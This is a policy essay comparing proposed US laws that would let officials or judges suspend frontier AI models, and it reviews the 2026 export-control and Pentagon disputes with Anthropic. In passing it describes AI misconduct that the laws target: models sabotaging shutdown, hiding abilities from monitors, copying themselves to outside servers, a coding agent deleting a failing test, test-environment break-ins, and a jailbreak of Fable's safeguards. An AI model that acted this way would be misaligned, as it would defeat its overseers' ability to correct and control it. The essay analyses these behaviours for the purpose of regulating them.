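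Verification organizations would judge a developer's precautions by a standard that few company policies contain. The precautions would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A private assessor would have to repeat this expected-risk calculation at least every six months. Two competent assessors could easily disagree, since forecasters' estimates of the risk differ more than a hundredfold. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond to the assessor's advice. The bill sets no fine for rejecting that advice, but it allows for regulations that would make some corrections mandatory.

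The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if any of these presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would apply to every frontier developer, including those too small to need a framework. The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security, who would have no veto. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, criticizes the bill for doing little to set up the under secretary's office.

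The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, with the same minimum number of victims and dollar amount. It defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A court might well interpret "imminent" more strictly, but a secretary who wanted to act early could rely on the literal definition.

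A company that disobeys an order can be fined up to $10 million for each day it continues. This is a serious penalty, unlike the fines in the state laws, because a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $27 million a day. Anyone who deliberately breaks an order can also go to prison for up to ten years. The order covers altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company can't escape it by slightly retraining and renaming the model.

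The bill also restricts the government. Orders under its emergency section would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The export controls that took Mythos and Fable off the market in June would be unenforceable if officials had imposed them for that reason. An administration that gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign military, could argue that the bill's restriction did not apply.

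The July bill would override state laws on disclosing catastrophic risks, auditing developers and reporting incidents, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's later revision would no longer override stronger state laws. It keeps the government's power to block a dangerous model, but Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three main bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

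### Powers that depend on an incident or a judge

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the bill as authority to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is narrower, because it lets the secretary of homeland security issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has already occurred.

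The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering others access to an AI system whose training would cost more than $100 million at cloud computing prices. They must be able to stop the system from running, cut off its users and shut it down, and they must report incidents within 15 days. A covered incident can be any of these:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
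- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only one item on the list requires any harm. AI agents often pursue unintended goals, for example when a coding agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. Since the list sets no minimum for how serious the goal must be, the secretary could treat many ordinary malfunctions as incidents. The order must be proportionate to the incident, which would be the company's best argument in court. The order has no expiry date, and a company that ignores it can be fined up to $20 million a day.

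None of the four counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The exception is sensible, since developers would stop testing for sabotage if a test could get their product shut down. But it could also cover Anthropic's four break-ins, which happened during tests, and OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which began in one. A lawyer for the government could argue that it doesn't, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an environment accidentally connected to the internet is not controlled. The company's lawyer would point to the words "other structured testing". Congress could settle this by exempting only conduct that stays inside the test.

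Anthropic's own proposal, the AEGIS Act, would give a judge the final decision on blocking a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays Politico's report of 16 October on the draft. The government could block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington for an order, and no other part of the government could suspend the model.

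The draft would also require tests, public reports and periodic reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) infers the draft's likely coverage from the policy framework Anthropic published in June. A developer of very large models would be covered if it had more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending threshold would bring in laboratories with little revenue that the FRONTIER Act leaves out. Like the July version of FRONTIER, the draft would override some state laws, although Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law.

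Anthropic's June document, *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), would make developers answer to "a government agency with the authority to act on the results" of their tests. Under the October draft, the agency would have to persuade a judge before acting. Anthropic had a recent reason to want that requirement, because the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier companies had done, but weaker than FRONTIER.

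*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft bill might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Whether this is true depends on how much the government can already do. No court decided whether June's export controls were a lawful way to stop a model, because Anthropic complied with them. If they were lawful, the draft would replace a quick power with a slow one. If a court would have struck them down, as a critic of the administration might expect, the draft would give the government a power it doesn't really have now.

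### Permission before release

Licensing bills would have officials make a decision about a model before its release, so they don't have to detect a danger in time. Two Republican-sponsored bills took this approach before the current Congress's main proposals. In 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and others proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department in the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*. In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers above a set level of computing power to have the Department of Energy test their models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* contrasts this requirement with the voluntary commitments the government had relied on until then.

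The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would require developers to give the energy secretary their code, training data and model weights on request. According to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), a company that deployed a model without complying would pay $1 million a day. The bill's programme would also recommend ways to manage or prevent superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", though nationalizing a company would take a separate decision.

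Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act is the main licensing bill in Congress. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve an advanced model before its developer could release it. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalizing what the Trump administration already does, but the bill would also make it easier for officials to hold back a release. Today they have to find a reason and a legal tool to do so, while under MONITOR they would only have to withhold approval.

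The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The government could block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Christiano suggested a similar limit in 2023, but on effective training compute, which officials can measure much more easily than capability. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and if AI kept advancing at its 2026 pace, the models they applied to would be very different from the ones its sponsors had in mind.

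Sanders and Casar's bill would have Congress itself make the central decision, by permanently banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, announced the bill on 3 September as "forthcoming legislation", and they introduced it later that month. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves it.

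How much of this an official would control depends on two phrases. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many people would say that the best current models already meet this definition. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that, on the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, thought might qualify as artificial general intelligence. The agency would therefore have to decide whether products that millions of people use are illegal. Under the other phrase, the pause ends once the agency is "up and running" with clear rules, so it would continue if the president never appointed the agency's leaders or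 Congress never funded it.

### One test result under three bills

Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue has trained a new model but not released it. An outside evaluator tests the model and finds that it gives serious help in making a biological weapon, including steps not found in textbooks or online. The company disputes the finding and wants to release the model next month. The FRONTIER Act, the AEGIS Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would each lead to a different result.

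Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would be one of the licensed verification organizations. The longest timetable for an order issued at the first opportunity looks like this:

1. On day 0 the evaluator determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It must refer the case to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.
2. On day 3 the secretary issues a provisional order against the release, on the basis of a preliminary judgement. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary states in writing that there is no time for this. Congress must receive a copy of the order within three days.
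3. By day 13 the company may ask for a hearing. The secretary, or an officer whom the secretary chooses, hears the case and must decide by day 43. The secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
4. On day 48 the provisional order lapses unless the secretary has replaced it with a final one, which requires a full written finding.
5. The company can now challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. The judge must set a timetable within ten days, but the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn it only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion.
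6. On day 138 the final order lapses. The secretary can renew it for another 90 days, as often as necessary, with a new finding each time.

A judge can stop the provisional order during its 45 days only on constitutional grounds. If the secretary then lets it lapse without issuing a final order, no judge will review whether the evidence justified it. The secretary can't issue another on the same facts, which limits the power. But 45 days is about as long as the training delay Amodei announced in November and called very substantial.

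The company can get the order lifted sooner if it fixes the problem, for example by installing classifiers that block the dangerous help, and applies to the secretary. The secretary must answer within 14 days and must lift the order if the imminent risk is gone. The secretary can also issue a narrow order, such as one that lets the company keep using the model for its own coding but forbids offering it to the public.

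If the company's own staff had found the problem, the government might have learned of it much later. A worrying test result is not an incident under the bill, so the 72-hour reporting rule would not apply. A large developer must send summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, and the verification organization can ask to see test results at any time. In the worst case, officials might learn of the danger only from the report the company publishes when it releases the model.

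The AEGIS Act also gives the evaluator 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but the 72 hours start only when the assessment ends. An evaluator who found the problem in the first week of a two-month review could apparently wait until the review was over to report it. The Commerce Department would then have to take its evidence to court. Federal courts can issue temporary orders in urgent cases, so a judge could act within days, but until then nothing would prevent the company from releasing the model.

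The ruling would depend on whether the risk was imminent. While the company kept the model private, it could argue that no terrorist had access to it. A month before a planned release, the government would have a stronger argument, but it would still have to convince the judge that this model made an attack with more than 50 victims likely enough, and soon enough, to justify the order. Test results are often ambiguous, and a judge might reasonably hesitate if the two sides' expert witnesses disagreed. If the government lost, it could appeal, but no other agency could hold the model back in the meantime.

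Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security would have no power to act, because the finding came from a structured test, nobody has died and the model has not acted on an unintended goal. The company could release the model, and the secretary could intervene only after an incident.

Even an attack might not be enough to justify an order. If a terrorist used the model's instructions to kill 200 people, the government would have to argue that giving those instructions was unintended conduct by the model that caused the deaths. If the secretary accepted that argument, an order could follow at once. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the secretary would have five days to answer; no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. A shutdown at that point would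 come too late to prevent the first attack, though it might prevent a second by the same method.

The act would work better if a released model began copying itself to other companies' servers, because homeland security could order a shutdown immediately without predicting how many people might die. Under FRONTIER, the secretary of commerce could also intervene, but would first have to judge that the model might contribute to a catastrophe.

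### The proposals in order of discretion

The table lists the proposals roughly in order of how much they leave to an official's judgement, from most to least. This is different from how strict they are, since a ban on every training run above a fixed size would be extremely strict but leave an official little to decide.

| Proposal and version | Whom it covers | What triggers the power | Who decides | What they may order |
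|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Advanced AI Act (April 2024) | Developers of systems in the upper tiers of concern | A request for a permit, or an emergency | Head of a new agency | Refuse permits, stop work, seize equipment |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Anyone developing advanced AI | The system's abilities | New cabinet-level agency | Remove dangerous abilities, destroy superintelligence |
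| SAFE AI Act (December 2026 draft) | Developers of advanced models | Government evaluation | New Commerce regulator | Block models, limit growth in capabilities |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Developers of advanced models | A planned release | New Commerce regulator | Withhold approval |
| FRONTIER Act (22 July 2026) | Any developer above 10^26 operations | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of commerce | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use |
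| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Companies earning $500 million a year from costly AI systems | An incident outside testing | Secretary of homeland security | Anything proportionate, up to shutdown |
| SB 1047 (February 2024) | Developers above 10^26 operations, or with similar models | A violation of the law | Judge, at the attorney general's request | Fines, shutdown |
| SB 1047 (August 2024) | Developers of models that also cost over $100 million | A violation; heavy fines need harm or an imminent threat | Judge, at the attorney general's request | Fines, court orders |
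| AEGIS Act (October 2026 draft) | The largest developers | Imminent risk from one of three dangers | Judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Stop release or use |

The next table follows four of the proposals beyond the initial decision.

| Proposal | Heaviest penalty | How the company can appeal | When the power expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Advanced AI Act | Prison | Through the courts | An emergency ends unless the president confirms it |
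| FRONTIER Act (July) | $10 million a day; ten years in prison | Hearing before the secretary, then a court once the order is final | After 45 days, then every 90 days unless renewed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $20 million a day | Petition to the secretary; federal appeals court | No expiry date |
| SB 1047 (August) | 30% of the cost of the computing power used in training | Ordinary appeal against the judge's ruling | The judge decides |

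The model bill of 2024 ranks first because its agency would have judged each project before it began and could also have seized equipment in an emergency. The Sanders and Casar bill would rank lower if it defined superintelligence precisely. As it stands, the agency would decide which systems are illegal. It would also control how long the pause lasts, because the pause would continue until the agency finished its rules.

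SAFE AI and MONITOR are harder to rank. MONITOR would give officials a decision about every advanced model, but each decision would concern only one release. SAFE AI's limit on the growth of capabilities would affect all of a company's future models, and officials would first have to decide how to measure a capability. SAFE AI ranks above MONITOR here because it would probably give officials more discretion.

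Either FRONTIER or the Kill Switch Act could be seen as giving officials more power. Under FRONTIER, the secretary of commerce can act on a prediction, which leaves more room for judgement than waiting for an incident. But under the Kill Switch Act, homeland security can issue an order after a minor malfunction, and the order never expires. A company that expected an unfriendly administration might prefer FRONTIER for its fixed limits and written findings, even though it lets officials stop a model before anything has gone wrong.

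SB 1047 and AEGIS leave the decision to a judge, though officials still choose whether to sue. A judge applying SB 1047 would have had to decide what care was reasonable, a flexible standard with a long history in the courts. AEGIS replaces that standard with numbers and a short list of dangers. This makes the power harder to stretch, but officials couldn't use it against a danger that isn't on the list. For example, a model could quietly help a small group take over a government without creating a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control.

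Senate leaders have considered combining these approaches. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report, describes talks in September between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The secretary of commerce could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a model. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". The bill would belong near the top of the table if Congress lets the secretary decide that, and near SB 1047 if Congress leaves the decision to the courts.

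## The objection that officials would misuse these powers

Someone can believe that an AI model might one day kill a million people and still object to giving officials these powers, because they don't trust a cabinet secretary to identify which model is dangerous. A law written to prevent a catastrophe stays in force even if none comes, and its powers pass to whoever wins the next election. An official who stops a harmless model can always say that it might have been dangerous. The company has good reason not to challenge the decision, because the same official will judge its next model.

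Libertarians made this case early. Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* attacked two 2024 proposals, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act and California's SB 1047. Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause reading of the Act, quotes Will Duffield of the Cato Institute calling it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a government order that blocks speech in advance, and American courts rarely allow one.

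Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes similar arguments against the AI Kill Switch Act in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He calls a mandatory kill switch over a communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because people feared its effect on speech. Thierer also doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop a real cyberattack, and expects companies to do the minimum the law requires instead of competing on safety.

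These objections contain five claims that could be true or false separately:

- Vague standards let officials decide each case as they like.
- Emergency powers outlast the emergency.
- An agency can withhold a permit from a company it dislikes.
- Whoever controls AI models controls speech.
- Rules are easier to tighten than to loosen.

### Checking the claims against the bills

The complaint about vagueness fits some bills now in Congress. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security could act whenever a system pursues a goal its developer did not intend, even a trivial one. The government's cybersecurity agency would write rules on which incidents count, according to the law firm Buchanan. Those rules could narrow this criterion, but they might not. The FRONTIER Act's definition of "imminent" is also loose.

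Reason gave a weaker example of vagueness, SB 1047, in which it counted more than 30 variations of the word "reasonable". A judge would have interpreted the word, and the new state division never had the power to refuse permission, although Reason wrote that the division would decide what the word meant and could block a research proposal it disliked. The bill first required reasonable assurance from developers, and later only reasonable care, whereas Reason claimed they would have to prove that their product could never cause critical damage.

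Reason was more accurate about the emergency powers in the federal model bill. It warned that the head of the new agency could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months, and that the agency could seize and destroy hardware in an emergency declared by the president. Reason did not mention that an emergency declared by the agency's head alone would soon have lapsed unless the president confirmed it. thezvi adds that the president's own declaration could last at most a year unless Congress extended it. Among current proposals, the complaint applies best to the Kill Switch Act, because its orders have no expiry date, unlike those under the FRONTIER Act.

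Only a licensing bill lets an agency refuse permits. The model bill of 2024 would have scored each applicant partly on its "reputation", which would have made it easy for officials to play favourites. Reason magazine exaggerated how many people would have needed a full permit, since weather forecasting, one of its examples, was on the bill's list of uses that qualified for a form of less than two pages. The MONITOR Act raises the same worry about favouritism today. The FRONTIER, AEGIS and Kill Switch proposals include no such permits, although officials could still choose which company to investigate.

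The model bill made rules easier to tighten than to loosen. Its administrator had to check every year whether the thresholds were strict enough, but not whether they were too strict. A court could set aside a stricter definition only if there was clear and convincing evidence that doing so posed no major security risk, or that the administrator had exceeded the agency's authority. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another critic, objected to a clause about reissuing rules that Congress had voted down. An agency normally can't reissue such a rule in substantially the same form, but the bill would have counted a rule as different if one important threshold or consequence changed by 20%. By contrast, the July version of the FRONTIER Act lets officials change its revenue and spending thresholds only in ways that exempt more companies.

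The claim about speech is harder to check, because the bills restrict models for the disasters they could cause, not the opinions they express. Duffield's objection applies most directly to licensing, which stops every covered release until an official approves it. The FRONTIER Act also lets the secretary issue an order against one model before release, but the secretary must tie the order to a specific danger. The courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects the release of a model. The Cato Institute fears that an administration could use safety powers to punish a company it considers "too woke". Existing consumer protection law already poses a threat to speech. The institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission intends to act against AI companies if the commission decides that ideological bias in a model deceives consumers.

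### A defender of the 2024 bill who shares the worry

Mowshowitz supports what the model bill was trying to do. He thinks any sane system would monitor large training runs, demand more precautions as models become more dangerous, and eventually require permission. He complains that libertarian critics such as Duffield condemn good and bad bills in the same terms, and so give no useful warning about the bad ones.

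But on thezvi he accepted several of the objections. He thought the reputation score could lead an agency to refuse Elon Musk a permit or lock out newcomers, and he wanted to delete the 20% clause. The bill left so much for the agency to decide later that a developer might spend a fortune on a model without knowing what the agency would require before allowing its release.

Mowshowitz wrote that we "regulate with the government we have, not the one we wish we had". He described a dilemma that better drafting can't entirely remove. If an agency applies fixed technical rules, a careless company can satisfy them on paper while ignoring their purpose, so the rules have to be stricter for everybody. If the agency instead judges which companies deserve trust, it can be more lenient with careful ones, but it can also favor its friends.

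Mowshowitz dislikes emergency powers but sees no good alternative. In his view, it makes little sense to wait for Congress to pass a law if the president concludes that an AI system is about to cause a catastrophe. He also argued in 2024 that the government could in practice already shut down a dangerous AI project. Two years later, the Commerce Department took two models off the market by sending a letter.

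### The export-control order of June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary early access for the government, for up to 30 days. The White House had planned a 90-day review, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, but shortened it after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies down relative to China.

Ten days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even those who lived in the United States or worked at Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

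*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain something that could work as a cyberweapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only when it refused. Anthropic replied that the method had found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

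The legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence to export something. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but never on this scale. This letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, yet it covered foreigners from every country.

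It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A customer who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible at first sight, but points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if existing law already covered such access.

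Other departments never reviewed the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that they were not required to (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler said the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risk, but when asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

On 26 June the department let a list of named organisations use Mythos again. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the second letter, which also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. In return, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future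 models. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that neither side explained what had changed technically. The controls lasted 18 days, but they gave officials a say in future releases.

R Street thinks the administration singled out a company it disliked, since it imposed no similar controls on other models with the same weakness. Hegseth, the secretary of war, made this easier to believe by publicly celebrating the order. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 later that month, so it was not only interested in Anthropic. OpenAI complied, though Sam Altman objected to "the government picking the customers". The government may have treated the two companies differently for political reasons, or just because OpenAI agreed to its request.

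Against this background, the Cato Institute argued in October that the government has never defined its own role. The year's orders and agreements list what companies must do, but not which agency judges whether a company has kept its promises, what counts as a failure, or how to appeal. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, has said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Kessler had told Congress that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" for developers that ignored the voluntary procedure. Either statement would make it hard for a developer to regard compliance with Executive Order 14409 as voluntary.

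Cato goes too far when it says that a company cannot turn to the courts. One of Anthropic's customers, the legal software company Legion Legaltech, sued over the order on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so the suit could not have protected anyone during most of the suspension. Anthropic had shown in March that it was also prepared to sue.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

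That earlier lawsuit arose from a dispute over contract terms. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon's contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that the contract allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it thought existing law did not yet deal adequately with AI surveillance and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control.

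According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would take one of two seemingly contradictory steps. He would either declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services because they were essential to national security.

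Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could do business with the company, even on unrelated work. The Pentagon issued formal designations in early March under two different statutes. Its whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after the two announcements. Meanwhile, he was still negotiating with Anthropic and told the company that a deal was "very close".

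Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing beforehand and violated the procurement statute. In the memorandum, the government had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". By the time of the ruling, it had abandoned its main technical claim, that the company could access its software after delivery. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

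On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the statute covers anyone who may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority decided that this did not require bad intent, and that it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates that changed its behaviour. The judges excused the missing procedure because of the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute. They also found that Hegseth had reacted to the failed negotiations and not to Anthropic's public statements.

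Both courts agreed that the company's speech was protected and that the government had harmed the company, but they disagreed about why the government did so. Lin noticed that nobody at the Pentagon had questioned Anthropic's trustworthiness until the dispute became public. The Washington majority emphasised the fact that the designation came when the talks failed.

The Pentagon's side has a serious argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes for the America First Policy Institute, which disagreed with Lin's decision. He argues that the military faces real uncertainty if an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. A general who relies on a model in combat needs to know it will follow instructions. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it hardly justifies stopping a contractor from using Claude for unrelated commercial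 work.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Anthropic says the blacklisting has lost it billions of dollars in business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*).

### Fewer powers or better-defined ones

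A critic can reasonably conclude from this that officials should get no more power over AI. The administration targeted an American company with one law about military intelligence and others about sabotage, though the company had, at worst, left a weakness in its safeguards and refused a contract. On this view, officials who stretch narrow laws this far will stretch broader ones further. Written limits did not help much in Washington, because the appeals court excused the Pentagon for skipping the required procedure. R Street warns that any later administration can now use export controls in the same way against any laboratory it finds inconvenient.

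The opposite conclusion is that officials already have the power, so refusing to pass a statute only leaves it undefined. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress has to set standards and a procedure. Anthropic agreed on the day its models went offline, saying it still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call government by informal deals "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Lin's ruling also supports this view, because she could strike down the designation under the procurement law partly because Congress had defined a supply-chain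 risk and set out steps the Pentagon had to follow.

The second reading is right only if the new statute replaces the existing powers. If Congress passed a careful law but left export controls available for the same purpose, an official could use whichever had fewer restrictions. The July version of the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's AEGIS draft both contain clauses meant to prevent this. Those clauses address the critics' concern better than any definition of "reasonable", though an official could still try to avoid the FRONTIER clause by giving a different reason for an order.

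Congress could also take away the misused powers without creating new ones. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defence bill under discussion in July would forbid the Pentagon from designating an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. A libertarian could consistently support this ban and oppose the FRONTIER Act. But if Congress removed every improvised power and passed no replacement, the government could not lawfully stop a model that was about to cause a disaster. This position therefore makes sense mainly for people who think such a disaster is very unlikely, or who trust the companies to act in time.

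### What each legal limit would prevent

A narrow trigger, such as an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths, keeps officials from using a catastrophe law on ordinary faults. The weakness in Fable would not have met that standard if Anthropic described it correctly, but it might have if Sacks was right about the cyberweapon. The trigger gives the two sides something definite to argue about, but somebody still has to decide who is right. It also slows officials down, because they must gather more evidence before they act. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that critics doubt anyone would ever use the blocking power in Anthropic's draft, since the standard is so high. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

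If Commerce had publicly explained in June what was wrong with Fable, outsiders could have asked why GPT-5.5 was still available. An explanation also gives a court evidence of motive, as the Pentagon's memorandum did, although officials who have read Lin's ruling will probably write more carefully next time. A short explanation takes only hours to write. The harder problem is that a detailed account of a jailbreak could teach people to use it. A statute could require officials to publish a summary at once and give the full evidence to the company, a judge and the relevant committees of Congress.

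Requiring a judge's order prevents an official from acting alone on a grudge, but it may also delay an urgent decision. The table shows when that delay matters by comparing the expected cost of an order under three rules, counting only the cost of mistaken suspensions and the risk from waiting. The calculation assumes that half of all orders are mistaken and that suspending a model costs its developer and users $100 million a day. It also assumes that a truly dangerous model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of causing a catastrophe and that a judge always decides correctly within three days. A life is valued at $14.2 million.

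| Who decides | Catastrophe would kill 1 million Americans | Catastrophe would kill 330 million Americans |
|---|---|---|
| The secretary alone, for 45 days | $2.25 billion | $2.25 billion |
| A judge, before any order takes effect | $213 million | $70 billion |
| The secretary at once, then a judge within three days | $150 million | $150 million |

For the smaller catastrophe, both rules that involve a judge do far better than letting the secretary act alone for 45 days, and it matters little whether the judge or the secretary acts first. For the larger one, waiting for the judge is by far the worst rule. Letting the secretary act at once, but for only three days without a judge's approval, works well in both cases. Neither of the main proposals does this. AEGIS requires the government to go to court first, while the July version of FRONTIER allows a provisional order to stand for up to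 45 days, during which a judge can hear only constitutional objections. The June suspension would have fitted within that period, so under FRONTIER Anthropic might have had no ordinary court review, though it would have been entitled to written findings.

Judges do not always decide within three days, or correctly. Anthropic asked the appeals court in Washington for emergency relief on 11 March, and the court refused on 8 April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the case then ran on an expedited schedule and still took 200 days from petition to ruling. An appeal that slow would come too late to lift an 18-day suspension. A fast appeal therefore needs a deadline for the decision itself, and FRONTIER sets one only for the judge's timetable. If the order stays in force during the appeal, a decision deadline would not delay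 the government in an emergency. However, judges would have to settle technical disputes quickly, which raises the chance of a mistake in either direction.

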